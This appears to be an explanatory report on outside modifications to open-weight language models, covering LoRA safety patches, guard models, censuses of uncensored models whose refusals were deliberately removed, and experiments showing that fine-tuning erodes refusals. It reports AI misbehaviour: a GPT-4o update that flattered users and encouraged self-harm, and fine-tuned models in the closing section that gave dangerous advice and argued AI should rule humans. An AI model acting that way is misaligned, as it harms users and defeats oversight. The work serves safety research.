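# Safety patches, adapters and guard models made by outside communities for open-weight AI models

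## What outsiders add to open-weight models, and how its safety is measured

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and change. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss are well-known language models of this kind. Developers usually release an instruct model, a version trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Third parties, meaning anyone other than the original developer, then build on it. They include hobbyists who shrink the model to fit a laptop, academic groups, non-profits and other companies. Much of what they make ends up on public hubs. The largest, Hugging Face, held more than 2.6 million model repositories on 28 February 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

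The developer no longer controls whether its safety training survives these changes, or whether outsiders manage to repair it when it doesn't.

### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it runs on its own servers, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which it released with open weights that August. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month. OpenAI acknowledged the problem at release in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which warns that attackers could retrain the model and that the company could then neither add protections nor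 revoke access.

A company that hosts its model can watch for abuse, limit how fast anyone uses it, cut off accounts, update the safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and notes that the developer loses all of them over downloaded copies. Hubs can still delist a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of researchers, considers delisting a real obstacle for casual misusers, but not for motivated ones, who can find a copy elsewhere or keep one on disk. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but cannot make anyone install it.

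A hosted chatbot typically has filters and monitoring around the model. These don't come with the downloaded weights, so third parties have to do part of the safety work themselves. OpenAI told developers that in some settings they would have to add their own safeguards to match those in its hosted products.

### What third parties publish

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if its maker further trained, compressed or merged another model's weights. Reusing only the architecture or code doesn't count. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced 146 derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1 over five generations. Five fine-tunes and thirteen compressed copies came directly from IBM's model, and the other 128 derivatives all descend from two of those fine-tunes. If either of the two lost some of IBM's safety training, its descendants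 were built on the weakened version.

A full fine-tune is a complete new model, made by training an existing model further on new data with every weight free to change. One example is CyberXP, a small Llama model that its maker trained to assess cyber threats. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a much smaller file that holds only a change to the weights, and the user loads it on top of the unchanged model. One uploader used LoRA to adapt Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B to competitive programming. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) includes both among its test models and records whether each model card, the uploader's description page, has a safety note, which the programming model's card lacks.

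A merge combines the weights of several models or adapters, such as Japanese-language and mathematics fine-tunes of the same original model. Merging takes little compute, but *Compress then Merge* (2026), which proposes a merging method, acknowledges that it makes a behaviour harder to trace to the data or adapter it came from. A redistribution is a compressed or converted copy of someone else's model posted under a new account, such as a version of Granite that uses fewer bits per weight so that it runs on a home computer.

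The remaining two kinds exist for safety. A guard model is a separate model that labels prompts or answers as allowed or not allowed. A homework app might run one on each pupil's message before the tutoring model receives it. A safety patch is a small add-on (an adapter, a weight change or a learned prefix) meant to make an existing model safer without full retraining. *Safety Direction Adapter* proposes one for models that others have already fine-tuned.

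### How a LoRA adapter works, and why it fits only one model

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, grids of numbers that multiply the signal passing through each layer. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving each such matrix W alone and learning a correction to it:

W' = W + sBA

B is a tall, thin matrix and A a short, wide one, so their product BA has the same shape as W. The number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A, is the rank r. The factor s sets the strength of the correction; Hu and colleagues write it as α/r, with α a constant. During training, W stays frozen and only A and B change. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is identical to the original when training begins.

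A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, B and A each have 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 entries, for a total of 65,536, or about 0.4% of the original. For rank r, the total is r(n_in + n_out), where n_in and n_out are the matrix's input and output sizes. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives this formula with the same example sizes. A rank-8 correction can change the layer's output in at most eight independent directions. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a task needs few directions, and on GPT-3 they found that a rank of one or two was sufficient even for matrices of rank 12,288.

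This saving makes adapters easy to share. Hu and colleagues cut the file for a customised GPT-3 from 350 GB to 35 MB by using rank 4 and adapting only two kinds of matrix. Storing one base model and a hundred adapters would take about 354 GB, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies. A user can also add BA to W, which leaves the model no slower than before, and subtract it later to recover the original.

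The same equation shows why an adapter is specific to one model. Its shapes have to match the model's, and *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) reports public adapters whose shapes don't match the base model they name. The numbers in BA are also specific to one W, because training chose them to correct that matrix. If the developer later releases an updated matrix W + D, a user who loads the old adapter gets W + D + sBA, a combination that nobody trained.

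In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this by continuing to train Llama 3.1 8B on biomedical papers, then Amazon reviews, then computer science papers, then news. They attached an adapter made for the original model to each of the four resulting versions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, all four scored below the original model with its adapter, but above the same versions without an adapter. The fourth version scored highest of the four, so the loss didn't simply grow with the amount of extra training. These scores measure task accuracy, not safety, but they give a good reason to retest a safety adapter after any change to the model under it. A shared model family name doesn't guarantee that an adapter will fit, either. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) notes that an adapter made for version 0.2 of a model can be fine for people who run 0.2 and wrong for those on another version.

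### Patches inside the model, guards outside it

A safety patch changes how a model computes its answers, while a guard model filters the model's inputs and outputs without changing it. Because a guard only reads text, an operator can use the same one with many different models and keep it when replacing any of them. A patch in the form of an adapter has all the limits just described, but it doesn't require running a second model, and it can in principle affect borderline answers that a guard could only pass or block.

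Anyone who has the weights can switch off an external filter, as Casper and colleagues stress, and can just as easily choose not to load an adapter. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) still consider guard models useful because they prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated misusers and give downstream developers a starting point. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* is a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

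The realistic customer for both tools is someone who wants a safe model but has accidentally weakened its safety. In *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) imagined a school app maker who customises a model without realising that the training has weakened its safeguards. They argued that such customers should get tools to restore the safety measures after fine-tuning, which is the idea behind safety patches.

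### The three things to measure

Researchers usually test a patch or guard by giving the model a set of harmful requests and measuring the share it complies with. This share is called the attack success rate, and lower is safer. Some tests state the requests plainly and others disguise them, so two rates are comparable only if the requests were the same.

Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The informative test questions are harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a stuck process on a server. General ability is how well the model does the tasks it is meant for, and researchers often measure it with exams like MMLU or with coding problems.

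The three belong together, as some invented figures show:

| Model | Attack success rate (lower is better) | Over-refusal (lower is better) | General ability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 8% | 6% | 70% |
| Fine-tune of it | 30% | 3% | 74% |
| Fine-tune with a safety patch | 10% | 9% | 73% |
| Model that refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The last model has a perfect attack success rate of zero but is useless, and a paper that reported only the first column would rank it first. The third row is closer to what a decent patch might do. It undoes most of the damage from fine-tuning, but adds some refusals and loses a point of ability. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the model is used. The instruct model is the natural baseline because the user would have had it without the fine-tune, and its attack success rate is also above zero.

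Safety tests need a way to decide whether each answer complied with a harmful request. Searching for phrases like "I can't help" takes little compute, but it misclassifies answers that open with an apology and then give the instructions anyway. Many researchers therefore use a judge model, a language model that reads the request and the answer and scores the answer against written criteria. Judge models also make mistakes, and these matter most for the safest models. Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests, and the judge catches 90% of those cases but also wrongly flags 5% of the safe answers. The measured rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.05 × 98%, or 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. For a model that complies half the time, the same judge gives 47.5%, which is nearly right. Comparing two models under the same judge is therefore more reliable than comparing figures from two papers,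 which may have used different judges.

Most of these tests measure refusal, which is only one part of alignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment as an AI's tendency to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. That includes many behaviors unrelated to refusing bad requests, such as sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with users even when that means giving them false or harmful information. Flattery was a large part of what went wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025, and counting refusals would mostly have failed to detect it. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss has separate sections on invented facts, bias and whether the model ranks a developer's instructions above a user's. A patched fine-tune could match its instruct model on refusals and be worse on all of these.

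### Published once, or maintained

A good score applies to one file on the day of the test, and its value a year later depends on whether someone maintains the artefact. Maintenance means numbering versions and keeping the old ones available, repeating safety tests after each change, and having a person or organisation that responds to fault reports. *Silent Updates* (2026) has a checklist for companies that host models, and much of it would also suit a patch or guard model. It covers whether there is a written policy for retiring old versions, whether the model card names the exact version tested, and whether the provider repeats and republishes the safety evaluation after an update.

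Older studies of Hugging Face suggest that few uploads would have passed. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) found that 71% of models had fewer than five commits, or recorded changes. Even a long history could mislead, because some training programs saved a commit at every step. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found 57% of major versions and 65% of minor ones missing from their owners' repositories, so users often could not go back to an earlier version.

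The people who use these models don't track versions closely either. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, followed 323 open-source software projects through 4,988 releases. Version updates made up 39% of the changes to ordinary software libraries. The researchers could barely detect updates to AI models, because only 16% of the 539 models had any version marker in their names. They also cite earlier work in which only 12% of projects specified a model revision. Projects that don't specify one may receive a changed model without noticing, while those that do will keep the old model's faults until somebody edits the setting.

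*Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who use open models, found that members particularly valued tools that keep working across model generations, and it suggests support programmes for maintainers. A guard model can keep working in this way, but a LoRA patch can do so only if someone keeps retraining it. Xu and colleagues estimate, as an illustration, that one retraining takes about four hours on a data-centre chip. That is manageable for a single patch, but a group that wanted to cover 2,000 fine-tunes with an adapter each would need about 8,000 hours for every update of the base model.

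Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harmful modifications after release as an open question. Casper and colleagues add that open models often pass through many hands in several jurisdictions, which makes it harder to say who caused a harm. A named maintainer at least gives users somewhere to report a fault but, like the original developer, can only publish a fix and cannot install it on anyone else's copy.

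## Counts of modified models on public hubs

Hugging Face listed 2.96 million public models in August 2026, up from 2.43 million in January, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises the hub's own mid-year report. Counts of derivatives, or modified versions of other models, vary by source. For Alibaba's Qwen family alone, the mid-year report gives 151,448 derivatives, while Fortune (2026) quotes an Alibaba statement from the same month that puts the number above 300,000. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 when including every model with a Qwen tag.

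Modifications that change a model's safety are even harder to count, because model cards often omit them. Researchers have mostly counted uncensored models, in which someone deliberately weakened or removed the trained refusals.

### The 10a Labs census

The most recent count is *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, which the AI security company 10a Labs published in September 2026. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for 43 terms that strongly suggest an uncensored model and 12 that suggest one only in context, including Chinese and Japanese terms. They also listed everything that 15 known producers had uploaded, and searched the hub's datasets. This gave 17,727 candidate repositories, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the candidates into types and rejected 30.3% as false hits.

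The remaining 12,360 consist of 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 redistributions, 547 merges and 178 datasets. That is about 0.5% of the 2.67 million repositories that Wu and colleagues found on the hub at the end of February, although their total also includes image, speech and other models. Nobody checked a sample of GPT-5's decisions by hand, and 10a Labs did not measure how many uncensored models its search missed. The search could easily have missed a model with an ordinary name and an empty model card.

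At least 1,055 accounts made the original uncensored models, and 61% of them published only one. Redistribution is much more concentrated. At least 1,011 accounts published compressed copies, but three of them made 52% of the copies, and the largest alone made 36%. That account takes requests from users, who have opened roughly 3,000 discussions on its request page. Another of the three runs a general conversion service with more than 26,000 models and does not specialize in uncensored ones.

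Uploaders released about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before November 2025 and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. 10a Labs attributes the jump to a new tool that automated the work and accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period, other originals still came to about 155 a month, so the tool may not explain all of the rise, though some uploaders may have used it without mentioning it. Part of the increase could also be an artefact, because the census includes only repositories that still existed when the researchers searched, and older uploads have had more time to disappear.

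Going by figures from Wu and colleagues, users added about 122,000 public models a month to the hub as a whole between September 2025 and February 2026, so 338 originals would be about 0.3% of new uploads.

### An earlier count with a wider definition

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, reported 11,598 uncensored models, which looks like nearly the same result. They compared this number with the more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face in June 2024, but they collected only 17,104 models, mostly by searching for 15 terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW" and for the names of 41 mainstream models. About 68% of the collected models were uncensored. That percentage is a poor guide to the hub in general, since the researchers were looking for such models.

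Their classifier linked each model to its parent models and training datasets. It started from 2,436 models and 171 datasets with known labels and used the links to infer the labels of the rest. It could therefore identify a model whose card didn't mention safety but named a training dataset full of harmful answers. On the models with known labels, it was right 98.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for keyword matching and 85.4% for a language model that read each model's metadata. The last of these is probably the closest equivalent to 10a Labs' method. It used a Llama model, which is less capable than the GPT-5 model 10a Labs used, so 10a Labs' error rate may be lower. The classifier still made some odd mistakes, such as labelling Meta's Llama-3.2-1B uncensored because its card has a disclaimer about risky outputs.

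The larger difference is in how the two studies define "uncensored". 10a Labs counted models whose safety training somebody had intentionally undone, while Lin and colleagues counted any model without proper safeguards, including official releases that never had them.

| | 10a Labs | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Publication dates covered | January 2024 to early March 2026 | March 2022 to July 2025 |
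| Candidates examined | 17,727 repositories, including datasets | 17,104 language models |
| What counts | Deliberate removal of refusals | No proper safeguards, for whatever reason |
| Classifier | One pass by GPT-5 | Links between models and datasets |
| Total | 12,360, including 178 datasets | 11,598 |
| Compressed copies in the total | 8,164 | 8,647 |

The difference between the two totals is not a reliable measure of growth. Excluding datasets, the later count is only 5% higher, but 10a Labs' own dates show that monthly output nearly quadrupled. Both totals also include compressed copies, so neither is a count of distinct models. Without those copies, Lin and colleagues have about 2,950 models and 10a Labs has about 4,000. A third study, cited by 10a Labs, profiled 8,608 uncensored models.

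Lin and colleagues tested whether their labels matched behaviour by putting 55 harmful questions to each of 84 uncensored and 22 censored models. They counted an answer as compliant if it contained none of 227 common refusal phrases. The uncensored models complied 69% of the time and the censored ones 23%, so the labels matched behaviour on average, though not in every case. One model made by merging two uncensored models complied 58% of the time, while the two original models complied 85% and 47% of the time. 10a Labs reports no such test, so its census counts repositories by what they appear to be, not by how the models were shown to behave.

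### Applications that use uncensored models

10a Labs also searched GitHub, the main public site for program code, and found 1,643 applications that include, recommend or default to an uncensored model. It classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their purpose was hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the rest as ambiguous. Its results have no category for harmless applications, although 16% of the total are document-processing tools.

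Lin and colleagues got a much lower figure, 6%. Two security professionals read through 1,045 GitHub repositories and found 229 applications that used uncensored models, of which they considered 14 malicious. These were 11 role-play and three storytelling applications that the study labels "not safe for work", including one that imitates Hitler. The reviewers thought that most of the 229 had benign purposes. The 10a Labs search was later and broader, which could account for some of the gap, but the two groups also used different criteria. The 25% is better read as one classifier's judgement than as a measured rate of abuse. Most of these applications are also obscure, with about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) in total, or roughly seven each.

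### Which models people download

*Economies of Open Intelligence* covers downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Of 1.88 million models, 851,000 had at least 200 downloads, and these accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. A set of 2,875 models, built from the 200 most downloaded models of each week, accounted for 49.6%. In its March article, Hugging Face attributes the same 49.6% to "the top 200" models overall, which appears to be a misreading.

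The mid-year report from 2026 has more extreme numbers. Only 14.4% of models, which works out to about 426,000, had ever reached 200 downloads, and 1.5% of the repositories received 99.2% of all downloads. The number of models that had reached 200 downloads was half that of a year earlier. A model's lifetime downloads can't shrink, so the two analyses must have counted differently and can't be compared to show a trend. Both show that most uploads have hardly any users.

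Downloads of uncensored models are also concentrated in a few of them. The models in the count by Lin and colleagues had 15,461 downloads on average, but only 8% had more than 10,000. Seven models account for about 40% of all the downloads, and all seven are official releases from the French company Mistral or the non-profit research group EleutherAI. The total therefore overstates demand for models with their safeguards removed, because it includes tens of millions of downloads of models that no third party had modified.

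Many people download models from groups that repackage them, rather than from the original developer or a fine-tuner. Three such groups accounted for more than 22% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*. The mid-year report counted 28,531 versions of Qwen models in GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, of which Qwen itself had published only 54. One of the three groups also redistributes uncensored models, and its 218 copies place it among the five largest redistributors in the 10a Labs census.

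Downloads are only a rough guide to use. The serving software vLLM automatically downloads a small, old Meta model during its tests, though hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. To limit this effect, *Economies of Open Intelligence* counts at most one download per user, model and day, and its main analysis ignores models more than a year old. Even filtered counts don't show whether a downloaded model then served a million people or was never used. Wu and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between likes and downloads. Compressed models made up 31.1% of their less-liked group but 14.7% of their most-liked one, with almost no such difference between groups split by downloads. A ranking by likes would therefore understate the redistributions that make up most of both censuses.

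### Why deleting an upload does not remove the model

Suppose a producer uploads an uncensored model to Hugging Face, which deletes it a month later. Everyone who downloaded the model in the meantime still has the complete weights and can run them without the hub or upload them again. One of those people may have already uploaded a compressed version under a second account, and that repository keeps working because it holds its own copy of the weights. Someone else may have copied the compressed version to a different hub, where Hugging Face can't delete it, and an application developer may have written a program that downloads it from there.

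All of these steps are common. The 10a Labs census has 2.4 redistributions for each original. Lin and colleagues found 3,826 (33%) of the uncensored models they studied on at least one of five other hubs. In their documentation, 43% of the GitHub applications mention Ollama, a separate registry of ready-to-run models, and 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. Compression doesn't seem to restore refusals. In tests by Lin and colleagues, a sample of compressed uncensored models complied with 68% of harmful requests, compared with 72% for the models they came from.

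To delete every copy, moderators would first have to find them all. 10a Labs could not identify the original base model for 6.3% of its entries, most of which were repackaged copies with custom names and incomplete metadata.

10a Labs concludes that removal at the producer's end does not meaningfully reduce availability. This is convincing for popular models, but the number of copies per original varies widely around the average of 2.4. One producer's 192 originals have about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while the rest average about 1.9. The census doesn't give the number of originals with no copies. If the hub deletes one of those, the model becomes unavailable to the public, apart from any copies people have on their own disks.

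10a Labs suggests that action against the few large redistributors would affect more of the supply than action against producers. That follows from the concentration, at least in the short run, though conversion is largely automated and other accounts could take over. The one partial test came when a redistributor with 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. The company writes that the models persist as copies elsewhere, but doesn't say how many of the 936 it could still find.

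### No matching count of safety work

No comparable census seems to exist for adapters and fine-tunes meant to make models safer, and nobody appears to have added up their downloads. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) found 49,982 valid adapters among 834,963 models on Hugging Face. It ranked them by base model, training method and dataset, which doesn't show how many were meant to improve safety.

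*Safety Direction Adapter* provides the closest thing to a count of safety-related derivatives, as a by-product of its search for fine-tunes to test. In January 2026, it collected 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters of four small base models, kept the 1,298 whose model cards contained certain keywords, and used a language model to read those cards. The language model classified 147, or 5.5% of the original 2,688, as documenting any safety-related intent or measure. The same procedure gave 324 of 3,353 derivatives (9.7%) for the larger Llama-3.1-8B and 12 of 132 (9.1%) for Qwen3.5-27B.

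These percentages don't measure safety improvements, because a card that says refusals were removed also counts as documenting a safety-related intent. The researchers chose eight fine-tunes with safety notes from the small models and Llama-3.1-8B, and two were uncensored. A third model's card advised human oversight, which doesn't make the model itself safer. The procedure could also have missed real improvements, since the keyword filter discarded more than half of the small-model cards and some uploaders may not describe their safety work. The paper gives no download figures for the models with safety notes.

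A systematic search found 3,471 uncensored originals, but there is no comparable count of protective modifications, only the handful of safety patches that a researcher can name from memory. Outsiders may well mostly make models less safe, but these figures are not enough to show it. Uncensored models are also easier to find. Their publishers tend to put "uncensored" in the name because users search for that word, while a safety improvement might be one line in the card of a coding model.

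Even accurate counts of safety-focused and uncensored models would not measure how much protection or harm results from them. A company might download a guard model once and run it on every customer message, while a hobbyist might download an uncensored model and never open it. A fair comparison would need equally thorough searches for both kinds of model over the same period, tests of how a sample of each behaves, and some evidence of who runs them.

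## Controlled experiments on how fine-tuning changes safety

In a controlled experiment, researchers measure a model's safety, train it on known data and repeat the test to see whether fine-tuning itself makes the model less safe. Counts of uploads can't show this, because people who publish uncensored models wanted them to be less safe.

### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

In the best-known early experiment, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a widely used collection of everyday instructions and answers (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023). After one pass through the data, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Dolly, a similar dataset, gave somewhat smaller increases. Screening the training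 data wouldn't have prevented this, because harmless examples pass through toxicity filters (*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, 2026).

Newer models have the same weakness, but its size depends heavily on the training method. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that full fine-tuning on only 100 Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 6.2% to 75.4% and cut its MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%. With 5,000 examples, the MMLU score fell to 28.0%, close to guessing on a four-choice exam, and few people would deploy a model that badly damaged.

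The LoRA results are more worrying in practice. After training on 100 examples, the attack success rate was 2.4%, slightly lower than before training. After 5,000, it was 44.8%, while MMLU stayed at 65.3%, so a developer who tested only the model's ability would have noticed little wrong. The same LoRA training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's attack success rate only from 7.3% to 9.1%.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) also found a large difference between models in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. After being trained to summarise chat conversations from the SAMSum dataset, Llama-2-7B-Chat became much less safe, while Google's Gemma 1.1 barely changed. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran their own tests under a common set-up and again found that harmless examples alone can compromise an instruct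 model.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) provide the main qualification in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They trained four models with LoRA and chose the settings that gave the best accuracy on the task, as a practitioner would. Harmful answers often became more common during the first two passes through the data, then less common. Some models ended up safer than they started, including Qwen3-4B after training on school maths problems.

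| Experiment | Model | Training | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi, Panda and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Chat summaries, all weights | 1.5% | 23.4% |
| Qi, Panda and colleagues | Gemma 1.1 7B | Chat summaries, all weights | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 5,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 44.8% |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | School maths, LoRA | 5.1% | 6.9% |
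| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | School maths, LoRA | 27.0% | 8.5% |

The experiments used different requests and judges, so only the change within each row is informative. Fine-tuning on harmless data can greatly reduce safety, but it doesn't always. A model that starts out fairly unsafe, like Qwen3-4B, has more room to improve.

### How much a score moves by chance

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how much safety scores vary when nothing important changes. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on Alpaca and on Dolly, repeating each run five times with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices during training. They then gave every version the 440 harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench test.

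Every fine-tune complied substantially more often than its starting model, but the size of the increase varied between repeats. In the most extreme case, compliance was 73% with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Part of this variation came from the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word. At a temperature of 0.7, one fine-tuned model refused a request for racist abuse on one attempt and complied on another. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average compliance of the Llama models but made no clear difference for Mistral.

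The paper calls both starting models instruction-tuned, but it links to the plain pretrained versions. If the researchers used those, the results are better evidence of noise in the measurements than of the loss of trained refusals.

Chance can't plausibly explain Guo and colleagues' increase of 69 points, but a single rise as small as the one from 5.1% to 6.9% in the table shows very little. Scores near zero probably vary less than scores near 80%, though measuring the difference requires repeated runs. Similarly, a patch that lowers the attack success rate from 30% to 25% in one run may have had no effect.

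Whether fine-tuning appears to make a model safer can depend on the test. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that after maths training, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful requests. Models that they trained on multiple-choice questions often answered harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard 3, the Meta guard model used as a judge, labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. Qwen3-4B's measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7% after such training, but much of the increase may reflect a lost ability to write sentences. The researchers recommend always measuring the coherence of answers alongside their safety.

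### Refusal in the first few words

One explanation is that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues also tested the pretrained Llama model, which has had no safety training. Starting its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. If a model's safety depends mostly on its first few words, fine-tuning only has to change those words to undo much of the safety training.

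The researchers tested this by restricting how far fine-tuning could change the first five tokens. Their method multiplies the training signal for the token at position t by a weight:

w = 2σ(βΔ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Δ is the log of the token's probability under the original model minus the log of its probability under the fine-tuned one, and β sets how strict the limit is at that position. Training starts with Δ = 0 and weight w = 1. If fine-tuning raises a token's probability to about 2.7 times its original value, Δ becomes −1. At positions two to five, where β is 2, w then drops to 0.24. From the sixth token on, where β is 0.1, w is still 0.95.

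With this limit, Llama's attack success rate after the summarising task was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and its summaries were nearly as good. This is fairly strong evidence, because the researchers intervened on the supposed cause. But Gemma started 96.7% of its refusals with "I am unable" and lost hardly any safety without the limit. A model with shallow refusals can evidently keep nearly all its safety after fine-tuning, so something else must also affect how much is lost.

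The depth of safety training can change with the order of the training examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reordered them and found about 2.7 times as much suppression of unsafe text between positions 20 and 100.

### Overlap in the weights

A second explanation is that safety and the new task depend on some of the same weights. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, cite earlier work in which changing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed safety, while changing a random 3% had little effect. They approximate the loss of safety from a small weight change d as:

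loss ≈ ½ dᵀFd

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the model's safe answers are to a change in each direction. They are very sensitive to a few directions and hardly affected by most. Springer and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training on an unrelated task curves towards those few directions even if it starts by avoiding them. The drift grows at least with the square of training time, and the damage grows with the square of the drift, so the damage grows at least with the fourth power of training time. At the fourth-power rate, doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16, though the result holds only early in training.

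They tested the idea by calculating an overlap score, based on the same formula, for models trained on seven datasets. When all weights could change, the score separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones. It failed for one set of Alpaca examples and didn't clearly work for LoRA, which many third parties use. The calculation needs the finished weight change, so a developer can use it as a warning before safety testing but not before training.

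Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a separate safety region in the weights of five Llama and Qwen models, which developers could protect during fine-tuning, but didn't find one. The directions that safety training had changed most were also important for learning in general. When the researchers removed those directions from a fine-tune trained on a mixture of maths and harmful data, harmful answers became less severe but maths accuracy fell too. This supports the idea that safety and other abilities overlap in the weights, which makes it harder to repair safety without damaging those abilities.

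Guo and colleagues found evidence connecting the two explanations. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the signal for refusing was still present in Llama, but a stronger signal for complying overrode it near the end of the computation. Copying the safe model's final-layer state into the fine-tuned model at the first word of the answer restored 96.9% of the lost margin between refusing and complying. Further training on ten safety examples reduced the attack success rate to 0%.

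Exam scores mostly held up after such repairs, but exams don't measure whether a model has begun to refuse harmless requests. Safety examples worked less well in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, where GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave harmful answers about 20% of the time after fine-tuning on Alpaca with up to 1,000 of them mixed in. That study used a different model and added the safety examples during fine-tuning rather than afterwards.

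### Similarity between old and new data

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that safety is more fragile when the fine-tuning data resemble the original safety data. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers did the safety training themselves, starting from a pretrained Llama 2. They trained one version on the 5,000 safety examples most similar to the later fine-tuning task and another on the 5,000 least similar. Both gave harmful answers about 7% of the time before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the rates were 44.7% for the high-similarity version and 39.7% for the low-similarity one. After fine-tuning on chat summaries, they were 39.0% and 35.7%.

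Similarity therefore accounts for about five points of a rise of more than 30. The 10.33-point difference that the paper highlights appeared only when the researchers also mixed safety examples into the fine-tuning data. The amount of safety data seems to matter at least as much as similarity, since a version trained on all of the roughly 7,700 examples reached only 32.3% after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

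There is better evidence that another kind of similarity matters, between the new answers and what the model would have written anyway. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones that Llama-3.2-1B had generated itself. Training on these damaged safety far less than training on the original answers. The training procedure was the same, so the unfamiliar content or style of the original answers must have caused most of the harm.

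### Narrow training can change behaviour broadly

Tests with harmful requests can miss other kinds of damage. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and several open-weight models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then sometimes behaved badly on questions unrelated to code, for example by giving dangerous advice or arguing that AI should rule over humans. The fine-tuned GPT-4o did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did.

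Models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The code was just as insecure in that case, so the apparent intent to deceive seems to have made the difference. The misaligned models also refused direct harmful requests more often than models trained to comply with them, so a refusal test alone would have understated the problem.

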